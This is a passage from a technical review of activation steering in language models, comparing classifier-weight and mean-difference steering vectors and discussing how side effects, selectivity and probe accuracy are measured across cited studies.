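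Many papers match random vectors by length instead of K. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), random vectors of the same length left the main score at about 3.22, while a vector for analogies raised it to 3.94. This difference is evidence for the analogy vector, but it may exist only because the random vectors disturbed the model less.

Random controls are also worth running when a classifier is used to validate an intervention. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) tried to change a model's hidden states to make a hard problem look easy. In Qwen, the chosen intervention lowered an independently trained classifier's difficulty score by 0.135. That would have looked like a modest success without the random control, which lowered the score by 0.370.

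### Equal KL need not mean equal harm

Sadeghi and Becker warn that two vectors with the same K on neutral text may disrupt a task by different amounts. Wikipedia sentences contain little computer code or arithmetic, so a vector could make the model worse at both without using much of the budget.

K is also an average, so K = 0.002 over 200 sentences could mean 0.002 nats on every sentence, or 0.4 nats on one sentence and none on the other 199. KL divergence doesn't account for meaning, so moving 5% of the probability from "begin" to "start" can produce the same KL divergence as moving it from "begin" to "end". K also covers only one token per sentence, so it can miss how a small change early in a long answer alters the rest. Luo and colleagues reduce this last problem by measuring KL over 16 tokens.

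Their vector against agreeing with false beliefs shows why a task needs its own test. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right, and tested two models with two scoring methods. In all four combinations, steering raised the score on prompts where the user was wrong, which is the result a paper would normally report. In three of the four, it also lowered the score on prompts where the user was right. The vector seems to have made the models contradict users in general, which they could detect only by including prompts where the user was right.

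### Completeness and selectivity

KL divergence measures how much changed, and a validation classifier can help identify what changed. Canby and colleagues were the first to define and measure two requirements together for interventions based on classifiers. Completeness, described in the previous section, measures whether the target property took its intended value. Selectivity measures whether another property kept its old one:

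s = 1 − δ(p̂_j, p_j)/m.

Here p_j and p̂_j are the validation classifier's distributions for the other property before and after the intervention, and δ is the total variation distance. The largest possible distance from p_j is m, which equals one minus the smallest probability in p_j. Suppose the classifier gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 before and 0.7 after. Then δ is 0.2, m is 0.9, and the selectivity is about 0.78.

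They combine completeness c and selectivity s into a reliability score, the harmonic mean

2cs/(c + s).

An ordinary average would give too high a score to an intervention with almost no effect. Such an intervention might have a completeness of 0.02 and a selectivity of 1, which average to 0.51 but have a harmonic mean of 0.04.

In the BERT experiment, the target was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the other property was the grammatical number of the noun just before the missing verb ("keys"). In the last layer, the validation classifiers were 99.4% accurate for the subject and 88.4% for the other noun. The table shows each method at its most reliable strength.

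| Method, in BERT's last layer | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear push to the other side of the boundary | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Best of three nonlinear gradient methods | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Better of two linear erasure methods | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

All the methods traded reliability against selectivity. Beyond a certain steering strength, selectivity fell and reliability levelled off or dropped. No method was reliable in every layer. The nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and the linear push did best in layers 10 to 12, so a result from the last layer may not hold in the middle layers.

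Selectivity covers only properties for which someone has trained a classifier, and here that was a single noun's grammatical number. A poor classifier can also make an intervention look selective. For example, a classifier that outputs 50% for every hidden state always gives a selectivity of 1, because the intervention can't change its output. Reports of selectivity should therefore include the classifier's accuracy.

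The 2024 experiment used BERT, which was already an old model, but the trade-off isn't peculiar to BERT. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* has since applied the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M, using the same kind of sentences. The linear push had a completeness of 0.95 in Llama and nearly 1.00 in Pythia, but its selectivity was 0.65 in Llama and 0.32 in Pythia.

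The paper also includes other grammar tests, in which the off-target property was the type of preposition near the end of the prompt. Many interventions in these tests had a perfect selectivity of 1. These scores may reflect the property more than the interventions, because the classifier has little to get wrong when a sentence has no preposition.

A validation classifier may also misclassify hidden states that an intervention has pushed outside their usual range. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) avoids this by checking the generated text. The model translates a sentence with and without an intervention on one grammatical concept, such as tense. The unaltered model then processes both translations, and classifiers for all other concepts label them. Selectivity is the share of translation pairs in which none of these labels differ.

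This version depends on the number of classifiers. If each of ten independent classifiers changes its label in 2% of pairs by chance, only about 82% of pairs will show no change. As with the semantic shift rate, comparing two samples from the unsteered model would give the right baseline.

### Relevance, fluency and task scores

For long responses, LLM judges usually score relevance and fluency. In the rubrics of *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, a relevance score of 0 means the response is unrelated to the instruction, 1 means it is minimally or indirectly related, and 2 means it addresses the instruction clearly and directly. A fluency score of 0 means the response is not fluent, 1 means it has noticeable errors or awkward phrasing, and 2 means it has minor issues at most.

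These scores detect a review that turns into a complaint about a hotel, or one that repeats "awful" to the end of the page, but not a fluent, relevant answer that is wrong. Task scores detect some of these errors. The same paper tests each steered model on general knowledge, mathematics, language understanding and strict instruction-following, and also measures truthfulness, social bias, unsafe answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones.

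To put such different scores on one scale, it computes

degradation = (score without steering − score with steering)/range,

with the sign reversed for scores where lower is better. If relevance falls from 1.8 to 1.4 on its two-point scale, the degradation is 0.20. If accuracy on a knowledge test falls from 60% to 55%, it is 0.05. The composite side effect is the plain average of eleven such numbers.

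The composite averages score changes across eleven tests, so a loss of 0.55 on one test and no change on the other ten gives 0.05, the same as a loss of 0.05 on all eleven. Improvements count as negative losses and can cancel real ones, and the paper finds that weak steering sometimes improves off-target scores. This cancellation may be acceptable for choosing a method, but it is misleading for measuring off-target shift, because an unplanned improvement is also an unplanned change. Averaging the absolute values would prevent the cancellation, although random noise would then push the average above zero even without steering.

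### What the AxBench score hides

AXBENCH combines the concept score C with the relevance score I (which Wu and colleagues call the instruct score) and the fluency score F, each from 0 to 2:

3/(1/C + 1/I + 1/F).

If any of the three is zero, the combined score is zero. The result is then averaged over responses. The harmonic mean is a sensible guard against vectors that force in the concept and wreck everything else, but one number can't separate the target shift from the off-target shift. Consider three vectors:

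| Vector | Responses, as (concept, relevance, fluency) | Average combined score |
|---|---|---|
| A | half (2, 2, 2), half (0, 2, 2) | 1.0 |
| B | half (2, 2, 2), half (2, 0, 2) | 1.0 |
| C | all (1, 1, 1) | 1.0 |

Vector A never harms a response, but it adds the concept only half the time. Vector B always adds the concept, but half of its responses ignore the instruction. Vector C makes every response mediocre in all three respects. Someone who needs a safe intervention would choose A, but the combined score does not rank A above the other two.

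The combined score also affects the choice of steering strength, because Wu and colleagues pick the steering factor that scores highest for each concept. A good answer that omits the concept, rated (0, 2, 2), scores 0, while a clumsy, loosely relevant answer that mentions the concept awkwardly, rated (1, 1, 1), scores 1. The selection rule can therefore favor a strength that does considerable off-target damage, and a method's side effects at that strength partly reflect the rule.

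The score misses some changes. Suppose someone steers a model toward the Golden Gate Bridge and asks for a bread recipe. If the answer is fluent, gives a recipe and works in the bridge naturally, it can score 2 on all three scales even if steering has changed the oven temperature. Similarly, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* notes in its comparison of benchmarks that the off-target part of AXBENCH covers only instruction-following and fluency.

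Reporting the three averages separately would be enough to distinguish the vectors in the table, which are (1, 2, 2) for A, (2, 1, 2) for B and (1, 1, 1) for C. Wu and colleagues partly do this by plotting the concept score against the relevance score at each steering factor, which lets readers compare different methods' concept scores at the same level of relevance.

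## Do classifier weights steer better or worse than mean differences?

In most direct comparisons, adding the mean difference changes a model's output more than adding a classifier's weights does. For some concepts the mean difference has about five times the effect, for others the two do equally well, and occasionally the classifier weights do better. Some comparisons also added vectors of very different sizes, so part of the mean difference's reported advantage may come from size rather than direction.

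### Early comparisons on truthfulness

Li and colleagues tried both vectors for Inference-Time Intervention in 2023 and used the mean difference for their main results. In the same year, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of how language models represent true and false statements. Sadeghi and Becker cite both papers as evidence that the mean difference can steer better than a trained classifier. But both papers were about truthfulness, and Im and Li note that the early comparisons used a single dataset or simple tasks such as classifying statements as true or false. Those comparisons couldn't show whether the mean difference also steers better for other concepts.

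### 500 concepts in AXBENCH

Wu and colleagues made the comparison much broader with AXBENCH, which takes its 500 concepts from a public list of short descriptions of sparse autoencoder directions. They tested two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The detection test also included hard negatives, which are texts that use a related word in a different sense. For the concept of river banks, a hard negative might mention a savings bank.

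This table gives the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, one vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Classifier that sees only word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The classifier and the mean difference showed no statistically significant difference as detectors, but the mean difference steered better at all four layers, with scores 1.6 to 3.1 times as high.

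Neither vector steered well. Each response's combined score is either zero or at least 1, so the classifier vector's average of 0.098 means that at most about 10% of its steered responses scored above zero, compared with at most 24% for the mean difference.

Classifier weights and mean differences probably tied on detection mainly because the test was easy. A classifier that used word counts instead of hidden states reached 0.914, so vocabulary alone was enough to identify most of the concepts. Later experiments in this section show that classifier weights usually detect harder concepts better than mean differences do.

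The steering comparison also has a weakness, because each vector's strength was a multiple of its largest detection score. A classifier tends to put little weight on directions along which hidden states vary a lot, so its largest score may be small, and the same multiple would move the hidden states less. Choosing the best multiple for each concept reduces this problem, but Wu and colleagues did not compare the vectors at strengths that cause equal side effects.

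Wu and colleagues trained the ReFT-r1 vector by adding it to the hidden states and adjusting it until the model assigned a high probability to responses containing the concept. They scaled each addition by the vector's own detection scores, so training shaped it for both detection and steering. As the table shows, it detected about as well as the classifier and steered more than five times as well. A direction that detects well can therefore also steer well, but ordinary classifier training does nothing to favor such a direction, because its loss doesn't depend on what the model writes.

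### Seven behaviors, and a problem of length

Im and Li compared the vectors on seven behaviors, including refusing requests, seeking wealth and accepting correction from humans. They steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model at layer 13, using two-choice questions. They trained the classifier for 1,000 steps of gradient descent and scaled its weights to the standard deviation of the hidden states along their direction, as in Inference-Time Intervention. They used separate questions to choose the best of six multipliers between 0.5 and 3 for each vector.

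Im and Li found that steering with the mean difference gave higher accuracy than steering with the classifier's weights on all seven behaviors, averaging 75% against 57%. The mean difference also did better on all seven when they subtracted the vectors to suppress the behavior. They take this as support for their theorem that the mean difference is the best single step from negative examples to positive ones.

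However, their plots for one behavior suggest another explanation. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, but the classifier's was much shorter. With multipliers capped at 3, it may never have shifted the activations far enough, in which case the comparison measured the vectors' lengths as much as their directions.

The results on questions that the model already got right are consistent with this. For every behavior, the mean difference lowered the probability of the right answer, by 7 to 53 percentage points, and the classifier vector raised it, by 1 to 12 points. The two vectors could produce this pattern even if they pointed the same way, provided the mean difference pushed hard enough to correct many wrong answers and spoil right ones, and the classifier vector pushed too weakly to do either.

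When the model wrote free-form answers, the classifier had a larger average effect than the mean difference, but only because of one behavior. GPT-4 rated from 0 to 10 how strongly each answer showed the behavior, and Im and Li measured the effect as the average rating after steering toward the behavior minus the average after steering away from it. Averaged over all seven behaviors, the effect was 1.65 points for the classifier and 1.09 for the mean difference. The mean difference had the larger effect on four behaviors and the classifier on three, including accepting correction, where the classifier's effect was 7.58 points and the mean difference's only 2.28. Im and Li conclude that the mean difference is the best method overall, which is a fair reading of the multiple-choice results but too strong for the free-form ones.

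### Every direction at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker avoided the problem of length by comparing all directions at the same level of side effect, measured as KL divergence on neutral text. They also tested intermediate directions from the family w_λ, which runs from a covariance-adjusted classifier direction at small λ to the mean difference at large λ. They used 13 values of λ from τ/1000 to 1000τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per dimension, plus the mean difference itself.

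They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, at a layer just before the middle of each model. For truthfulness, they computed the directions from 408 TruthfulQA questions and tested them on the other 409. For sentiment, they computed them from 1,000 Yelp reviews and tested them on another 1,000.

Detection was best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean difference, the AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering was best at much larger values of λ, between 10τ and 316τ. Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to treat all directions within one standard error of the best as tied, but even with ties included, the best directions for detection and steering did not overlap in any of the six combinations.

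A vector can steer a model even when it detects the concept poorly. In Gemma, mean differences had AUROCs of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet steering with them clearly changed the model's behavior, so screening vectors by detection accuracy would have excluded them.

### Truthfulness and sentiment gave different results

For truthfulness, steering with the direction at λ = τ had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference. Part of the reason is the angle between the two directions, whose cosine similarity was only 0.25 to 0.46 across both concepts. The side-effect budget allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as the push along the mean difference, but this was not enough to make up for the angle. With a cosine of 0.25 and a push 1.4 times as long, for example, the component along the mean difference is only 0.35 times as long as the mean-difference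 push.

For sentiment, the direction that best detected it steered about as well as the mean difference, with 99% to 111% of its effect. Directions between the two steered better than either. To avoid choosing a direction that had scored well by chance, Sadeghi and Becker chose the best direction on one half of the test data and measured it on the other half, where it had 27% to 56% more effect than the mean difference. For truthfulness, the same procedure gave gains of at most 10%, and none met the standard set in advance.

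Much of this contrast came from the choice of texts. The sentiment directions came from the first 120 words of each review, but the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words, followed by "Overall, the experience was". In a second experiment, Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves. For truthfulness, they removed an instruction that had appeared only in the steering prompts and used the same template for both tasks. The table gives each effect as a multiple of the mean difference's effect in the same experiment.

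| Concept and model | λ = τ, original texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Chosen direction, original texts | Chosen direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
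| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

When the directions are computed from the same kind of text used for steering, the results for sentiment are much closer to those for truthfulness. The direction at λ = τ has 22% to 54% of the mean difference's effect, and the gain from an intermediate direction disappears in Llama and Gemma and shrinks in Qwen. The good results for sentiment classifiers therefore depended largely on computing the directions from one kind of text and steering on another. But that mismatch is common in practice, so the original results may still be relevant to someone who trains a classifier on existing documents and then steers a chatbot.

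Gemma's truthfulness result was the opposite, with the direction at λ = τ beating the mean difference by 30%. This was mainly because the mean difference's effect on the margin between the true answer and the best false one fell from 0.56 to 0.19 nats. Even here, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best detecting directions were.

The matched experiment changed more than one thing at once. For sentiment, it also computed the directions from texts shortened to 24 words, which lowered the best AUROC by about 0.01 to 0.03. The experiment therefore shows that the ranking depends on the texts, but not which property of the texts is responsible.

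### Other layers and another way of steering

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the original experiment at ten layers in each model, with six directions instead of fourteen. Directions nearer the mean difference steered better in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer at all.

The advantage of intermediate directions was less consistent. For sentiment, it appeared at every layer where the mean difference had an effect. For truthfulness, it appeared at layers 16 and 18 of Llama, layer 15 of Gemma and six of the ten layers in Qwen. Some of these gains are large only in relative terms. At layer 20 of Qwen, an intermediate direction had 2.4 times the effect of the mean difference, but the mean difference had an effect of only 0.125 nats there, about a fifth of its effect at layer 14. All these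 runs used the original, unmatched texts, so the sentiment gains may shrink at other layers too.

They also tried rotating the hidden state toward a direction instead of adding the direction to it. In the four combinations where rotation reached the side-effect budget, the best direction for steering was again closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was. With rotation, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference on truthfulness by 73% in Llama and 40% in Qwen. But the amount of rotation depended on the current hidden state, and for the intermediate directions it was larger on the test prompts than on the neutral sentences used to set the budget. The intermediate directions may have done better partly because they were applied more strongly.

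### Carrying directions from one model to another

The difference between a scoring rule and a step also matters when someone moves a direction to a different model. Sadeghi and Becker ran 12,800 neutral texts through two models, A and B, and fitted a linear map from A's hidden states to B's:

h_B ≈ M h_A + c.

A steering vector is a displacement, so the constant c in this map cancels. If h_A moves by δ, the predicted h_B moves by Mδ.

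A classifier has to give B's hidden states the scores that it gave A's. This requires a second map, fitted in the opposite direction:

h_A ≈ N h_B + d.

Substituting this into the classifier's score gives

w·h_A ≈ (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·d,

so the weights for model B are Nᵀw. Suppose B represents everything as A does but with numbers ten times as large. A step of 1 in A then becomes a step of 10 in B, while a weight of 1 becomes a weight of 0.1.

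Three models and two concepts gave twelve transfers. The transferred classifiers kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own classifier. The transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own mean difference and did worse than the classifiers in 11 of the 12 cases.

These percentages exaggerate the gap because AUROC has a ceiling. If the target's own classifier has an AUROC of 0.96 and the transferred one has 0.89, the transferred classifier keeps 85% of the above-chance AUROC (0.39 out of 0.46) but only about 70% of the separation between the classes, measured in standard deviations. On that scale, the classifiers kept 65% to 79% and did better than the mean differences in 9 of the 12 cases.

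The maps may also account for some of the loss. They explained 48% to 70% of the variance in B's hidden states on new neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness or sentiment. A poor map could damage a steering vector even if both models could be steered in corresponding ways. The twelve cases also share the same three models, so they are far from independent. Nine of the twelve were inconclusive under the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set for calling a direction "shared" between models.

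Using the wrong formula did much more damage. Classifiers moved into Gemma as if they were steps kept almost none of their above-chance performance. Gemma's mean differences had almost no steering effect when moved into the other models as if they were classifiers, whereas the correct formula preserved 62% to 81% of the effect.

The sentiment vectors transferred into Gemma from two other models had about 70% of the steering effect of Gemma's own mean difference, even though their cosine similarities with it were −0.17 and −0.02. Most of the length of Gemma's mean difference probably lies along directions unrelated to sentiment, as its poor AUROC also suggests. A low cosine similarity with a model's own mean difference is therefore weak evidence that a vector won't steer that model.

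### Trained classifiers with a tuned penalty

Sadeghi and Becker calculated their directions from a formula instead of training classifiers for these tests, so their percentages may not apply to trained logistic classifiers. They measured steering by the probabilities of words and answers, not by generated text. They also computed and tested the truthfulness directions on the same dataset. For a third concept, whether the model can answer a question, the classifier end of the family steered about as well as the mean difference in two of the three models.

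Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RAPTOR* that a trained classifier can supply good steering vectors if its L2 penalty is tuned carefully. Their method tries 100 penalty values for each model, layer and concept, and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on separate data. It standardizes the hidden states before training, then converts the trained classifier to work on the raw ones.

In a check across six datasets and 28 layers, a flat boundary could separate the training examples perfectly in 152 of 168 cases. In those cases, the classifier's penalty largely determines which direction it learns.

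Tuning made the classifiers better detectors. Across six models and six datasets, the tuned classifiers averaged 86.6% accuracy at the best layer, compared with 83.6% for logistic regression with a fixed penalty and 82.7% for the mean difference. Unlike in AXBENCH, the mean difference was clearly the weaker detector.

The mean difference was the most stable direction, however. Gao and colleagues removed a random 20% of the training examples, recomputed each direction, and repeated this 20 times. The typical cosine similarity between the resulting directions was 0.99 for the mean difference, 0.90 for the tuned classifier and 0.81 for the classifier with a fixed penalty.

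Their theory explains how stability relates to error. Suppose each trained direction consists of a component of length a along the ideal classifier direction and a random component of length s at right angles to it. If two classifiers come from independent samples, the cosine between them is approximately

a²/(a² + s²),

while the cosine between either one and the ideal direction is a/√(a² + s²), the square root of that value. A cosine of 0.81 between two classifiers would then mean a cosine of 0.9 with the ideal direction. The measured values are probably too optimistic for this calculation, because any two runs shared about 80% of their examples. And the ideal direction in this theory is the one that classifies best. More data would bring the classifier closer to it, but that wouldn't help if the best steering direction lies elsewhere.

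The evidence on steering is weaker. Gao and colleagues report a 100% success rate for every concept they steered, but they defined success as the classifier's own probability reaching 0.9999 or 0.0001. Their method calculates the push needed to reach that value, so the result is circular. The median push lengths were between about 4 and 12, but some were much larger, up to 249. The classifier's score can also be a poor measure of the text. In one of their examples, the model wrote, "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society," after a push toward hate speech.

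They also ran a blind test on generated text, in which an LLM judge rated the sentiment of responses to 100 neutral movie prompts, each run three times. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average was 1.74 without steering, 2.14 with the method of Zhao and colleagues, which combines many classifier directions, and 2.88 with the tuned classifier. Quality scores for the two steering methods were nearly identical. The tuned classifier therefore steered better than the other classifier-based method, but the effect was small, and the averages covered only the 160 of 300 cases in which every response was valid. The test did not include the mean difference, so it can't show whether classifier weights steer better or worse.

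Steering directions from recursive feature machines have also worked well, but they come from a nonlinear classifier's gradients, so their success is weak evidence of how well ordinary classifier weights steer.

Gao and colleagues' vectors may also steer less well than they could because the penalty is tuned for accuracy. In Sadeghi and Becker's main experiments, the best λ for steering was at least about ten times the best λ for detection. The two penalties are on different scales, so the values don't transfer, but a stronger penalty than the most accurate one may well steer better. Anyone with a trained classifier could test this with little extra work by refitting it with several penalties, then choosing among the resulting vectors and the mean difference by their effect on new prompts when side effects are equal.

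## Does a classifier's accuracy predict whether steering will work?

A classifier's accuracy does not reliably predict which layer is best for steering or which concepts can be steered, and its score on a prompt does not reliably predict how steering will affect the model's response to it. Some related measures do better. Researchers often use accuracy to choose layers and concepts because it takes seconds to measure, while testing a steering vector means generating and scoring many responses.

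### Choosing a layer

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, tested the shortcut on three speech-recognition models, which make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. They tried to reduce the errors for one group by moving the model's hidden states for that group's speech toward its hidden states for a group with fewer errors. They computed steering vectors from both mean differences and classifier weights, and added each vector at a single layer.

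Across layers, classifier accuracy correlated with how much steering reduced errors for speaker age in the model HuBERT, but not for speaker sex in the model Whisper. When steering used mean differences, the rank correlation for age in HuBERT was 0.64, and the classifier was most accurate at layer 13 while steering worked best at layer 12. For sex in Whisper, the correlation was 0.004, and the classifier was most accurate at layer 9 while steering worked best at layer 23. When steering used classifier weights, the correlation was 0.51 for age in HuBERT on another set of recordings and −0.29 for sex in Whisper, which is not significantly different from zero.

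Noise may explain part of the Whisper result. The improvements that held up for speaker sex were only about 0.24 percentage points, and if the true differences between layers are that small, which layer looks best depends largely on chance. None of the 22 settings that Bourrel and colleagues re-examined lowered a group's error rate by as much as 0.7 points.

They also found that steering can change a classifier's score greatly without any benefit. In Wav2Vec2, they used classifier weights to push recordings of men toward "female" at layer 4. At the next layer, a classifier labelled 99.87% of these recordings as female, up from 8.09%, but the word error rate rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%. Later layers undid nearly all of the change, and at the last layer a classifier labelled 40.6% of the recordings as female, compared with 39.7% without steering.

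Fading is only part of the explanation. After a similar push in Whisper, the last layer's classifier still labelled 96.5% of the recordings as female, yet errors fell by only 0.24 points. The largest improvement, 0.68 points for Spanish speakers in HuBERT, came from a push that moved only 47% of recordings into the target class, though this was measured on just 36 recordings.

*Stories in Space* (2026) reports the same fading in a language model. Steering with classifier weights at a single layer, chosen for its accuracy, did not change the model's behavior, and classifiers more than a few layers later no longer detected the steering. When the steering covered a range of layers, its effect lasted through to the output. Steering at the most accurate layer may therefore fail only because one layer is not enough.

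The layers where a classifier is most accurate can also be too late for steering. In models that take several kinds of input, such as text and sound, *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that steering usually peaked before classifier accuracy levelled off. The paper explains that steering works best when the model has the information but has not yet settled on a token. One model, MiniCPM, did not fit the proposed formula because its steering peaked late. There may also be a delay during training. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) compared models of different sizes at different stages of training, and found that classifiers could detect concepts before steering along the classifier direction had any effect.

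Accuracy can also be too high at every layer to distinguish between them. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained classifiers on Gemma-2-2B that exceeded 93% accuracy at all 26 layers. Billa then steered with mean differences, using the classifiers only to choose the layer. Steering at the most accurate layer had 87% of the best layer's effect for arithmetic, 40% for geography and 1% for continuing sequences such as the days of the week.

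### Reading mistakes without correcting them

The medical study *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* tested whether a classifier that recognizes mistakes can help correct them. Llama 3.1 8B answered each of about 10,000 exam questions ten times. The study focuses on "overthinking", which it defines as wrong answers to questions that the model got right in at least 60% of its attempts. At the best layer, a classifier told these wrong answers from right ones with 81.5% accuracy. Accuracy was lower, at 71.6%, for telling them from other kinds of mistake, only 4.9 points better than always guessing the more common of the two categories.

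The study then tested 29 steering configurations on a separate set of 1,273 questions, and none reliably raised accuracy. The configurations included vectors from mean differences, classifier weights, and hidden states at the end of the prompt, as well as steering at several layers. Steering with mean differences for particular kinds of mistake changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). A vector for correct answers in general lowered it by 12.1 points.

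Several controls make a simple technical failure unlikely:

- The same software successfully steered refusals, so it was adding vectors correctly.
- In three configurations examined more closely, steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers, so the pushes were not too weak to matter.
- Erasing the overthinking direction from the hidden states cost 3.6 points, while erasing random directions changed accuracy by +0.3 points on average. The direction therefore overlaps with something the model needs.
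- Nine configurations on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, all changed accuracy by less than one point.

Each test had only about a 20% chance of detecting a real effect, so the conclusion depends on the results as a whole, which mostly share the same questions. The conclusion also applies only to fixed linear pushes. A small neural network trained to edit the hidden states raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 wrong answers and making 104 correct ones wrong.

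The timing of the signal may explain why the classifier helped so little with steering. It recognized overthinking with 71.6% accuracy from the hidden state at the end of the answer, but with only 54.4% accuracy, close to guessing, from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. So most of what it detects arises while the model is writing. The classifier may be detecting the result of a reasoning error, in which case changing the signal would not undo the error.

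A signal like this can still help decide when the model should abstain. On the test questions, a classifier for correctness had an AUROC of 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best of five uncertainty measures computed from a single answer. Withholding the 40% of answers the classifier scored lowest raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. Asking the model to state its confidence gave a slightly better AUROC of 0.635, but the changed prompt made its answers less accurate. A majority vote over ten attempts was 72.7% accurate without withholding any answers, but it took ten times as much computation.

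*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports a similar gap between prediction and steering in a model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. A classifier using the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles predicted whether its answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including classifier weights, a mean difference and directions trained to raise the success rate. None consistently helped, but the tests were small, and one used only 12 new tasks. When the model could withhold 30% of its answers, choosing them with a classifier that used the full reasoning raised accuracy on the rest to 92.6%, compared with 88.4% using features such as answer length.

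Even a perfectly accurate classifier may not provide a direction that steers the model. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a classifier distinguished true statements from false ones with 100% accuracy. Adding its direction to the model's hidden states, at strengths up to 8.6% of their typical length, produced no orderly change in how often the model answered truthfully.

An accurate classifier may steer poorly because it relies on features that the model hardly uses. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to break the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B into features. They ranked the features by their alignment with a truth classifier and by their importance to the model's output, and the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that were important to both the classifier and the model changed up to 27% of the model's outputs.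 Removing the same number of features that were important only to the classifier changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

A stricter accuracy test can rule out some of these cases. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, changes the part of the input that determines the concept and checks whether the classifier's output changes to match without retraining the classifier. A classifier that relied on an accidental correlation should fail this test. Even a classifier that passes may be detecting information that the model ignores, so the study measures steerability separately.

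### Readability through the model's own output layer

Billa proposes a predictor that requires no training. It uses the logit lens, which takes the hidden state from a middle layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's final normalization and output vectors. Billa's measure, linear accessibility, is the share of prompts for which the highest-scoring token is the correct answer.

A trained classifier can use any direction that separates its examples. Linear accessibility is much stricter, because the information must already be in a form that the output layer can turn into the right word. For arithmetic in Gemma-2-2B, linear accessibility was zero through layer 19, then 0.004, 0.26, 0.55 and 0.69 at layers 20 to 23.

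If the later layers passed a steering vector d through unchanged and normalization had little effect, adding d would change the logit of each token y by roughly d·u_y, where u_y is the token's output vector. The measure therefore predicts steering, which works well when d gives the target word one of the largest logit increases. For a vector meant to change "Europe" to "Asia" or the reverse, the target word ranked third in the vocabulary. For odd and even numbers, it ranked below 13,000th, and steering did almost nothing.

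To compare concepts, Billa wrote 25 sets of prompts with a common format, each with two possible one-word answers. The steering vectors were again mean differences. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Possible answers | Highest linear accessibility at any layer | Largest rise in the target word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Europe / Asia | 0.41 | 0.198 |
| even / odd | 0.27 | 0.006 |
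| solid / liquid | 0.21 | 0.146 |
| positive / negative | 0.13 | 0.019 |
| ancient / modern | 0.00 | 0.000 |

Across the concepts, the rank correlation between these two quantities was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts like "ancient / modern", for which both values are near zero. Among concepts with a linear accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was still 0.84 to 0.93 in three models, but only about 0.5 in the other two. When Billa compared sets of prompts that differed in format and number of possible answers, the correlation fell to 0.18 and was not significant.

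Accessibility can also be low because the model can't answer the prompts correctly. On prompts that Gemma-2-2B answered incorrectly, accessibility was at most 0.17 for all five of the broader prompt types that Billa examined layer by layer. A low value therefore does not show whether the concept is hard to steer or the prompts are too difficult for the model.

Linear accessibility also did well at choosing layers. It found the best layer, or one almost as good, for four of these five types of prompt. It failed for geography because it chose the last layer, where the logit lens is unreliable, but it succeeded once Billa excluded that layer. However, always steering at the second-to-last layer would have achieved at least 79% of the best effect for every type and at least 92% for four of them, so linear accessibility was little better than this much simpler rule.

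That simple rule probably suits single-word answers better than longer text, because the test measures the next token and steering at a late layer directly affects that token's logits. For refusals in a small Llama model, Billa found strong effects from the middle layers onward. Across the eight layers tested, the effect of steering correlated at 0.945 with how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless requests. Separation along the steering vector itself may be informative when an unrestricted classifier's accuracy is not.

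### Separation and agreement along the mean difference

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested this idea on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about behaviors and attitudes, such as seeking wealth and religious belief. For each dataset, it computed a mean difference vector from 250 pairs of answers and used it to steer Llama 2-7B-Chat at layer 13 on 500 other questions. It then measured how much steering changed the logit of the answer that matched the behavior, relative to the other answer.

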